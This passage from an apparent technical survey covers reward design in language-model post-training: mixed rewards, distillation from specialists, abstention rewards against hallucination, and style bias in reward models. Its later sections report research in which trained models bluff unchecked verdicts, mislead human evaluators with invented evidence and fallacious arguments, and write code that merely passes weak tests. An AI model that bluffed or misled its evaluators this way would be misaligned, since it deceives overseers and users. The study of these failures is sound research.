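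Rules score V3.2's answers to reasoning and tool-use tasks, with adjustments for length and for keeping to one language. For general prompts, a generative reward model scores the answers using a rubric specific to each prompt. Both kinds of score go into a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average but does not divide by its standard deviation, so the scale of each reward affects how much the model learns from it. Suppose half the answers to a mathematics problem earn 1 and half earn 0, while half the answers to a general prompt earn 0.8 and half earn 0.7. The advantages are ±0.5 for the mathematics problem and ±0.05 for the general prompt, so the mathematics problem has ten times the influence. Dividing by the standard deviation would make all of these advantages ±1.

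DeepSeek also trained a variant, V3.2-Speciale, on reasoning data alone. It reasons better than V3.2, but it also had a weaker length penalty and extra training on proofs, so its lead doesn't measure how much mixing in preferences hurts reasoning.

### Separate prompts, weighted sums and gates

NAVER and DeepSeek reward correctness on some prompts and human preference on others. GRPO compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so it never compares an answer scored for correctness with one scored for preference. The two rewards affect each other only because both are used to update the same parameters.

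Some prompts call for both rewards, such as a request for a good summary in under 300 words. Let $v$ be 1 if an answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and let $z$ be its reward-model score after subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. A weighted sum adds the two:

$$r=v+\lambda z$$

A gate instead counts the preference score only if the answer passes. Wang and colleagues used one in the instruction-following stage of the two Nemotron-Cascade models that always reason:

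$$r=\begin{cases}1+\dfrac{1}{1+e^{-z}} & \text{if } v=1\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } v=0\end{cases}$$

The fraction maps the preference score to a value between 0 and 1. The table shows both formulas applied to a group of four summaries, with $\lambda=1$ for the sum.

| Summary | $z$ | Weighted sum | Its advantage | Gated reward | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, well written | +1 | 2 | +1.34 | 1.73 | +1.28 |
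| Within the limit, badly written | −1 | 0 | −0.45 | 1.27 | +0.68 |
| Too long, well written | +1 | 1 | +0.45 | 0 | −0.98 |
| Too long, badly written | −1 | −1 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.98 |

With the weighted sum, the well-written summary that breaks the limit scores higher than the badly written one that keeps it, so training makes breaking the limit more likely. The same could happen in mathematics if a reward model gave a high score to a confident wrong answer. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces this risk. In a group of eight answers, two values of $z$ can differ by as much as 4, so only a $\lambda$ below 0.25 guarantees that every passing answer scores higher than every failing one.

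Limiting the preference score to a small enough range would give the same guarantee without a gate, because the bonus could never make up for a failed check. The gate matters most when all the answers fail. They all earn 0, so the model learns nothing from them, whereas adding the two rewards would train it to produce failed answers with higher preference scores. When all the answers pass, the gate has no effect, and the rewards differ only by preference score.

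Wang and colleagues introduced the gate to protect Arena-Hard scores during instruction training. With the gate, the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 45.5 to 83.3 and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 56.2 to 81.3. Both models' Arena-Hard scores still fell, by 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively. The team gives no figures for the early experiments, so it isn't clear how much the gate helped.

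*Nemotron-Cascade 2* drops the reward model from instruction training for the next model. This saves compute, and is possible because preference training now comes after instruction training.

### The practical costs of mixing

A mixed batch has to accommodate tasks that work best with different settings. These are the ones Wang and colleagues chose for separate stages of Nemotron-Cascade's 8-billion-parameter model:

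| Stage | Longest answer, in tokens | Sampling temperature | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 12,000 | 0.6 | 0.000002 |
| Mathematics | 24,000, rising to 40,000 | 1.0 | 0.000002 to 0.0000025 |
| Code | 44,000 to 48,000 | 1.0 | 0.000004 |

When both rewards are trained together, slow checkers also delay fast ones. In Wang and colleagues' code stage, testing each batch of 1,024 programs took almost 20 minutes. Running the tests asynchronously cut this to about seven minutes.

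Even a small penalty may need to differ between subjects. In mathematics, Wang and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to reasoning that switched languages. That penalty harmed code training, so they used 0 there. They suspect the harm came from groups of sampled answers in which none was acceptable. In such a group, a wrong program whose reasoning stayed in one language earned 0, which was better than −1, so GRPO reinforced it.

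Developers can manage some of these differences within one stage. DeepSeek found that different subjects benefit from different strengths of KL penalty, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* mixes only tasks whose answers are similar in length and take a similar time to check. One stage of about 70 steps combined multiple-choice science questions (55% of the data), tool use (30%) and structured output (15%), and no benchmark score fell. But mixing doesn't always prevent interference. When the team added other subjects to its training on long documents, scores on unrelated benchmarks fell.

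### Training specialists and merging them

Developers can instead train a separate specialist with each reward and then merge the specialists into one model, the student. They usually merge them by on-policy distillation, which GLM-5's developers also used to repair forgetting. For each prompt, the student's teacher is the specialist for that kind of prompt.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* used three teachers, all descended from the same fine-tuned model:

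- The mathematics teacher was the fine-tuned model itself, before any reinforcement learning. It was already strong in mathematics, and some later training had shortened the model's reasoning.
- The preference teacher was the fine-tuned model after preference training.
- The third teacher had trained on instruction following and then on the mixture of science, tool use and structured output.

This arrangement avoids the problem of scale. Reward-model scores and verifiable rewards have no common unit, but each of these teachers provides the same kind of signal, the ratio of its probability for a token to the student's. The signal is also much more detailed, because every token gets its own advantage.

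On the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2, 52 steps of distillation raised the student's score from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of ordinary preference training raised it to only 80.7. In creative writing, both methods raised the score from 40.6 to about 71. In a separate test on mathematics alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, and GRPO reached 91.0 after 25. However, distillation's step counts leave out the preference training that produced the teacher.

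### Distillation against mixed and sequential training

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Xiaomi and Peking University, provides the most direct comparison. The team fine-tuned a pretrained 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. It then tried several ways of combining the three skills in one model. The table shows how much of each specialist's improvement the combined model achieved, where 0% means no better than the fine-tuned model and 100% means as good as the specialist.

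| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| All rewards in one stage | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Combining the specialists' parameter changes | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| One stage after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |

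Distillation's lead over mixed training is small. The two methods differ by about 0.2 points in average accuracy on AIME 2025 and 2026, and by 1.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. Mixed training scored higher on AIME 2025 and IFEval.

The loss from consecutive stages is larger. Ma and colleagues trained that model on instructions, then mathematics, then software engineering, and it got worse at mathematics during the last stage. But they tried only this order, and the negotiation experiments by Hua and colleagues suggest that another order could have done better.

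Distillation also needed fewer examples. It levelled off near the specialists' performance after about 25,000 examples in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while mixed training needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each to come close. As with Nemotron-Cascade 2, these figures don't include training the specialists.

The results support mixing or merging over that sequence of stages for tasks such as mathematics and software. They don't show which method best combines correctness with preferences, because none of the three subjects in this experiment was general human preference.

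### Large models that use specialists

Xiaomi used the same method for MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. The student matched or beat its specialists on five of seven benchmarks and trailed them by 2.2 points on IFBench and 0.8 on SWE-bench Verified. Ma and colleagues don't report a version of this model trained on mixed rewards. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among other large models that learned from several teachers.

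DeepSeek's change of method is the most striking because it had argued for a single mixed stage only months earlier. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists "entirely replaced" that stage. The team writes that distillation largely avoids the loss of performance often seen with mixed rewards, but its account of the method gives no scores to support this. Preferences still play a part in training the specialists. For tasks that are hard to check, the model being trained also judges answers against rubrics, and it learns to judge better during training.

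DeepSeek-V4's distillation compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Comparing only the token that the student wrote takes less computation, but the team found that it gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable. *Motif 3* (2026) nevertheless used this single-token comparison to merge seven specialists.

They also switched off the checkers during merging, so the student learned from the specialists alone. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model with twelve specialists, argues that reinforcement learning has already built the reward into each specialist's probabilities, so adding it again is largely redundant. This is plausible, but a student trained this way also learns any bad habits that a specialist picked up by exploiting its reward.

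*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) also used specialists, after several subjects proved hard to balance in one run of reinforcement learning. Its distillation method compares each specialist with the model that specialist started from, instead of with the student, so the signal reflects only what the specialist learned in its own training.

### Where merging falls short

Merging can also favour some skills over others. *Open-MOPD* (2026) points out that when the training objective sums losses over tokens, subjects with longer answers have more influence. If a batch has equal numbers of mathematics prompts with 10,000-token answers and chat prompts with 1,000-token answers, mathematics supplies 91% of the tokens. Ma and colleagues divide each answer's loss by its length, which should remove this imbalance.

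The student can also get worse at skills that no specialist covers. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes how NVIDIA addressed this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier version of the student as the teacher for those areas.

A student model can also match its teachers on familiar tasks but get worse on harder ones. Yichen Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, trained specialists from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three mathematics datasets and merged them in various combinations. On harder competition problems, the merged models scored an average of 11.2 points below the original model, while models trained on mixed rewards scored 15.7 points below it.

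The specialists had also become worse at the harder problems, so the team repeated the test with a stronger, 32-billion-parameter teacher. The students nearly matched this teacher on the easier problems but were still 3 points below the original model on the harder ones. Combining a capable teacher with broader training data removed the loss.

Yichen Wang and colleagues also tested tasks that need two skills at once. After learning from one teacher model for code and another for long documents, the student model improved at each skill separately. But on coding problems that involve long documents, it did about as well as before training and worse than either teacher. The team did not test tasks that need both correct reasoning and an answer that people like, such as explaining a difficult proof clearly.

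## Does rewarding correct answers make a model truthful?

Rewarding correct answers makes a model right more often, but it doesn't teach the model to admit what it doesn't know. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else favours guessing. In controlled experiments, models trained this way almost stopped saying "I don't know". Whether they also gave more wrong answers depended on how much their accuracy improved. Scoring a wrong answer lower than no answer has cut errors by more than half, though the models usually gave somewhat fewer correct answers too.

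### Three meanings of "truthful"

On a checkable question, being truthful just means giving the correct final answer.

An open answer, such as a short biography, makes many claims, so a single mark of right or wrong does not describe it well. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses two measures:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{true claims in the answer}}{\text{all claims in the answer}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{relevant facts in the answer}}{\text{all relevant facts}}$$

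Suppose ten facts belong in the biography. An answer that gives only two of them has 100% precision and 20% recall. An answer with twelve claims, eight of them true and relevant, has 67% precision and 80% recall.

The third meaning is willingness to say "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. On short factual questions, every response is correct, wrong or an abstention, so the three shares add up to 100%. Researchers usually call the wrong answers hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods that a model states confidently.

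### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer scores 1 and any other response scores 0, a guess scores 0.3 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, a guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so abstaining is better.

For any chance $p$ of being right and any penalty $L$ for a wrong answer, guessing pays when

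$$p-(1-p)L>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above a confidence of |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why false answers persist. Pretraining produces false answers because a model cannot infer an arbitrary fact from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks the team examined mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth gives partial credit for "I don't know".

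Their argument is mainly about benchmarks, which influence training indirectly when developers use them to choose between models. It applies more directly to a reasoning stage, where the same right-or-wrong score is the reward.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, shows how accuracy can hide the difference between two models. These are their results on SimpleQA, in percent:

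| Model | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it scores −51 and the other model −4.

Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) added the scoring rule to each SimpleQA question and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose. But with rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

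### How GRPO treats "I don't know"

Suppose a model gives eight responses to one question, of which two are correct, four are wrong and two say "I don't know". The table shows their advantages under a right-or-wrong reward and under a three-valued reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

| Reward | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
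| Three-valued | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |

The right-or-wrong reward discourages abstaining as much as it discourages a false answer. It also reinforces lucky guesses, which makes the model more likely to answer than abstain. The three-valued reward makes abstaining more likely here because more attempts were wrong than right. With four correct answers and two wrong ones, the advantage of "I don't know" would be −0.30, which would make abstaining less likely. The 50% threshold therefore applies within each group, and abstaining is reinforced only when fewer than half of the answers given are correct.

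*Honesty Is a Race* tested a similar threshold in actual GRPO runs. In one setting, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model received a reward of $r$ for a correct answer to a grade-school mathematics problem, $b$ for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. When it answered, its initial accuracy $p$ was about 70%. The simple prediction is that the model keeps answering if $pr/b$ is above 1. With $r = 1$, this means $b$ must be below about 0.7.

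Across this setting and six others, no run that started above the threshold collapsed into the response that earned $b$ without a check. Some runs that started slightly below it also avoided this collapse, because training raised the model's success rate before it stopped attempting the task. Starting accuracy therefore predicts the outcome well but not perfectly.

Other settings tested bluffing. A model had to either call a program correct or give an input that exposed a bug. The checker could confirm a bug, but the verdict "correct" was rewarded without any check, so a model could safely bluff by calling a faulty program correct. Increasing the reward for confirmed bugs prevented this bluffing, but too large a reward could make models call correct programs faulty. When the reward for a confirmed bug was three times the reward for "correct", two code models called about half of the correct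 programs faulty.

A model that bluffs may still hold the right answer internally. In a related logic task, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity before reinforcement learning. After the model had learned to bluff, the classifier could still read the true verdict from that activity. Training had changed what the model reported but apparently had not erased its ability to work out the answer.

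### Hallucination before and after reasoning training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran the clearest before-and-after test of abstention in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. When given questions with no answer, all four models refused less often than they had before training. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant, the refusal rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

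In one such problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the problem gives the average of the rest. The researchers had removed the statement that the numbers start at 1, so the problem had no unique solution. A model trained only on correct answers assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Results on ordinary factual questions are mixed. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found much higher hallucination rates on three benchmarks after reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on long reasoning texts. The researchers traced most errors in 200 samples to faulty reasoning steps and blamed rewards that don't depend on those steps. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that models trained only by fine-tuning got worse on two factual benchmarks, as did most models trained only by reinforcement learning. Models trained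 with both tended to hallucinate less.

That last finding is weaker evidence about training than it seems. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers compared the model with its own non-reasoning mode, which measures the effect of reasoning before an answer, not of a training stage. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but treats the effect of complete training pipelines as disputed. DeepSeek-R1's rising SimpleQA scores don't settle the question because they count only correct answers.

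Part of the disagreement comes from arithmetic. Correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%, so errors increase when abstentions fall by more than correct answers rise. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found both outcomes with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant. They trained it on one set of factual questions and tested it on four, with and without documents retrieved by a search. The figures are average percentages, and abstentions are what remains after correct and wrong answers.

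| Documents supplied? | Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| | Three-valued reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Yes | None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| | Three-valued reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The right-or-wrong reward eliminated almost all abstentions, both with and without documents. Without documents, accuracy rose by only 4.6 points, so errors rose by 10.2 points. With documents, accuracy rose by 14.5 points and errors fell by 6.4 points. A reasoning stage can therefore reduce false answers where it teaches the model to find the right ones, but increase them where the model lacks the knowledge.

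### What three-valued rewards cost

Without documents, about 60% of the Llama model's answers were correct under the three-valued reward, compared with 37% under the right-or-wrong reward. But the model trained with the three-valued reward answered only about half of the questions, and it gave fewer correct answers overall, by 5.7 percentage points without documents and 7.8 with them.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $a$, guessing pays above a confidence of $(1+a)/2$. These are the results on CRAG, the benchmark from which the training questions came, with documents supplied:

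| Reward for "I don't know" | Guessing pays above | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, because it gives the largest difference between correct and wrong answers. But that measure also values abstentions at 0, so it favours the matching reward. If each abstention counted as half a correct answer, a reward of +0.5 would score higher, by 51.6 points to 49.2. The best reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which is greater for a question about drug doses than for one in a pub quiz.

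The model still answered ordinary mathematics problems after the training. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. When the team instead fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" to every question it had failed in all 256 attempts, it abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K problems. This resembles the needless refusals that some safety training causes.

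A preference reward did not reliably solve the problem either. In tests by Wei and colleagues, the Llama model's wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 49.6% after RLHF when it was given documents, but rose from 53.1% to 57.8% when it was not. A reward model can learn to score an honest "I don't know" above a confident falsehood, but only if the comparisons it is trained on favour the honest answer.

Three-valued rewards can also go wrong early in training. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always get a positive advantage. *KARL* (2026) reports that such groups dominate what a model learns about abstaining, and that a fixed three-valued reward can make it abstain too much and never recover. Wei and colleagues did not see this, so the risk probably depends on the model and the difficulty of the questions.

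*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) varies the reward for refusing by question. Apart from scaling and penalty terms, a refusal earns $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's estimated chance of being right. A model with a 70% chance earns 0.7 on average by answering and 0.3 by refusing, and at 30% the values are reversed. This discourages refusals on questions the model can probably answer, but it requires a good estimate of $p$. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead tunes a single abstention reward, and finds that a moderate one reduces errors without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

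*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further and gives "I don't know" the same reward of 1 as a correct answer. After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual benchmark. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It therefore answered about 18% of all the questions correctly and 27% wrongly. A model could get the maximum reward by never answering, so the reward alone doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B still answered almost half of the questions.

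### Rewarding facts in open answers

A model can also exploit a factuality reward when a question calls for a long answer. If the reward measures only precision, the share of claims that are true, the safest response to a request for a biography is one obvious sentence. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) therefore rewards precision, level of detail and relevance to the question together. Without the reward for relevance, a model could add detail by making true statements about something else.

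Checking every claim by searching the web is slow. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* replaces the search with a checklist of facts prepared in advance and a reward model that judges truthfulness. The checklist rewards only facts that the starting model could already state correctly. This should discourage the model from making up facts, but the checklist can't reward a true fact that it omits, and the model being trained can still exploit errors in the reward model.

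### Teaching answers first and refusals second

A simpler remedy is to add unanswerable questions to the training data. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for refusing to answer them. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant then refused 85% of unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell by 5 points on GSM8K and 7 points on 40 competition problems, and stayed the same on MATH-500. The smallest model hardly changed with 10% unanswerable problems and needed 30% to learn to refuse.

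The assistant also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, although its training contained only mathematics. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge. But the test contained no answerable factual questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%.

In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) taught the two lessons in separate stages of GRPO. Their models had to answer questions from supplied documents and cite them.

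1. **Answers and citations.** The first stage used 300 answerable questions. A statement containing the right answer earned 0.5, plus another 0.5 if the cited document supported it. A bad citation cost 0.5, which cancelled the reward for the answer.
2. **Refusals.** The second stage used 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable from the documents. It kept the first rewards and added up to 1 for refusing an unanswerable question.

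The team scored the models on correct answers, appropriate refusals and citations, and averaged the three scores. Across three models and three benchmarks, training in both stages improved the average by 6.8% over the second stage alone and 12.5% over the first alone. The refusal score improved most, by 15.8%. The two-stage models beat those trained only in the second stage in seven of nine comparisons.

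These are the results for the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B on ExpertQA, a benchmark that the team did not use in training:

| Training | Questions answered (%) | Correctness | Refusals | Citations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 40.3 | 43.7 | 42.7 | 42.2 |
| First stage only | 99.4 | 36.7 | 25.9 | 50.8 | 37.8 |
| Second stage only | 80.8 | 38.9 | 45.6 | 49.0 | 44.5 |
| Both stages | 52.7 | 39.6 | 60.9 | 57.1 | 52.6 |

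After the first stage alone, the model answered almost everything, as expected from the incentive when every training question has an answer. After the second stage, it answered less often than before training, while correctness stayed slightly below its starting level. Sim and colleagues suggest that learning to answer, cite and refuse all at once gives a noisy signal. However, the two-stage models had more training in total, and the team did not test a single mixed stage of equal length.

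Refusals in this study depend on whether the documents contain the answer, not on how confident the model is. If the documents do contain it, even a wrong answer scores 0.5 in the second stage and a refusal scores 0, so training still favors guessing.

Another part of the study compared training orders for assistants that don't reason before answering. Some were fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers before GRPO and others afterwards, in some cases with an added round of DPO on preference pairs. Imitation and preference training before GRPO beat the reverse order by 15% on average. This supports putting preferences before verifiable rewards, at least when the preference pairs teach the same skill as the rewards.

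### How often leading models guess in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests recall of facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The testing company defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{partial answers}+\text{questions not attempted}}$$

The rate therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give a correct answer, not how often it is wrong overall. In December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest, 8%. A model that knows little can still have a low rate if it says when it doesn't know.

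Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it failed to get right. If each wrong answer subtracted nine points instead of one, it would score about −29, while a model that got 50% right and only 2% wrong would score 32.

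These tests cover only finished models, which differ in size, pretraining data, rewards and effort settings, so differences in their results cannot be traced to a training stage. To do that, researchers would need to test saved versions of one model from before and after each stage on the same questions, and count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

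## Does the preference stage trade accuracy for style?

Preference training can trade accuracy for style, but doesn't always. Reward models learn to give higher scores for length, formatting, confidence and flattery as well as quality, so an assistant can raise its score without improving its content. In a 2024 experiment, preference training made wrong answers more convincing while barely increasing the share of correct answers. However, NVIDIA's preference stage, which used a large reward model, made a model less wordy and more accurate.

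### How style gets into the reward

The comparisons used to train a reward model record which answer someone preferred, but not why. If people often choose answers with lists, a reward model can predict their choices better by scoring answers with lists higher, even when the list doesn't help the reader.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, traced this effect from the training data to the finished models. They examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a public preference dataset used to train many reward models. People had chosen the answer with list-style formatting 65.5% of the time when only one answer had it, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it.

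The team then had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. In one example, the plain answer mentions healthy blood pressure, and the version with jargon uses the term "hemodynamic homeostasis". Reward models and AI judges chose the version with more structure 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across five features, their choice differed from the majority choice of three human judges in 39.4% of comparisons.

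Reward models disagreed with people on about 15% of the pairs that tested lists, but on more than half of those that tested jargon or vague claims. People therefore largely shared the reward models' preference for lists. People and reward models each chose the flattering version about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. An AI judge that labels preference pairs, as DeepSeek-V3 did for R1, could therefore add a preference for flattery that human labels would not contain.

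AI judges can also exaggerate a mild human preference. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people chose an answer with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, over a plain version 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges chose the formatted version 73–97% of the time.

The preferred answer isn't always the longer one, though. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports that the longer answer is preferred 79% of the time in one dataset and only 27% in another. A reward model's bias towards length therefore depends partly on the pairs its developers collect.

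Even a small bias can matter during training, because GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group, which enlarges slight differences. If all the answers to a prompt are equally accurate, formatting alone can determine which ones the model learns to write.

### Polished wrong answers and plain right ones

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested whether style can outweigh accuracy by creating answers with deliberate flaws and having crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to score a fluent false answer above a clumsily written true one.

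*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists two related faults in AI judges: they prefer attractive formatting even when the content is wrong, and they prefer answers that cite authorities, whether or not those answers are correct. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, so a higher win rate may be weak evidence of other qualities.

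But style does not explain every mistake a judge makes. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), researchers took 72 student solutions to mathematics problems that an AI judge had badly misgraded and rewrote them in a standard style without changing the reasoning. The judge still badly misgraded 88.9% of them. A reward that ignored style would therefore still be unreliable wherever the judge cannot follow the argument.

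### Evaluators misled after preference training

The experiments above test judges on fixed answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model trains against such judgments. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems. People judged the models' work from before and after reinforcement learning.

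For each passage question, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. An evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming test, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. A false approval is a wrong answer that an evaluator accepted.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approvals |
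|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passage questions, reward model trained on judgments of this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Each passage question has only two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing.

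The passage model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtly fallacious arguments. The programming model wrote partly incorrect code that passed the evaluators' tests. Its code was also harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

Automated tests determined the reward in the programming experiment, so its result is not strictly evidence about preference models. Wen and colleagues noticed that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. A verifiable reward with weak tests can therefore also teach a model to produce work that only looks correct.

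The time limits probably made the evaluators easier to mislead, since their error rate on the passage questions was above 40% even before training. The models were also small, and neither had been through a reasoning stage. However, a similar pattern appeared in the newer rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, where training made medical answers more complete but less factually correct.

### Style control

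Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with one strength $\beta$ for each model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the group behind the site, introduced style control, which adds terms for differences in style. With length as the only style feature, the chance that model A beats model B becomes

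$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z)}},\qquad z=\frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\ell_A+\ell_B}$$

Here $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $\gamma$ measures how much length affects votes. Dividing by the total length makes the difference proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens gives a $z$ of 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

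Suppose A always writes short answers and B often writes long ones, with these results:

| Length of B's answer | $z$ | Votes | Won by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A's | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Three times A's | −0.5 | 300 | 120 |

A wins 180 of the 400 votes, or 45%, so the ordinary ranking puts B first. The regression with style control separates the two effects:

- At equal length, A wins 60% of votes, so $\beta_A-\beta_B=\log(0.6/0.4)=0.405$.
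- When B's answer is three times as long, A wins 40%, so $0.405-0.5\gamma=-0.405$ and $\gamma=1.62$.

The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, so it puts A first. The real calculation fits all the models at once and includes length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that length had the largest effect and formatting mattered much less. When they controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

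The adjustment can also discount real quality. The team notes that a step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better. If B's longer answers won because they explained more, the regression would still attribute those wins to length. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to vary length at random while keeping the content the same.

Style control also adjusts only for features that someone has measured. The first version did not include confidence or flattery. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that adds the number of emojis and the emotional tone of each answer.

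On January 24, 2025, four days after its release, DeepSeek-R1 shared first place in the style-controlled ranking with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental Gemini model. Its popularity with voters therefore did not depend only on length and formatting. The ranking was still changing as votes came in. It also covered only the finished model, so it doesn't show how much the preference stage contributed.

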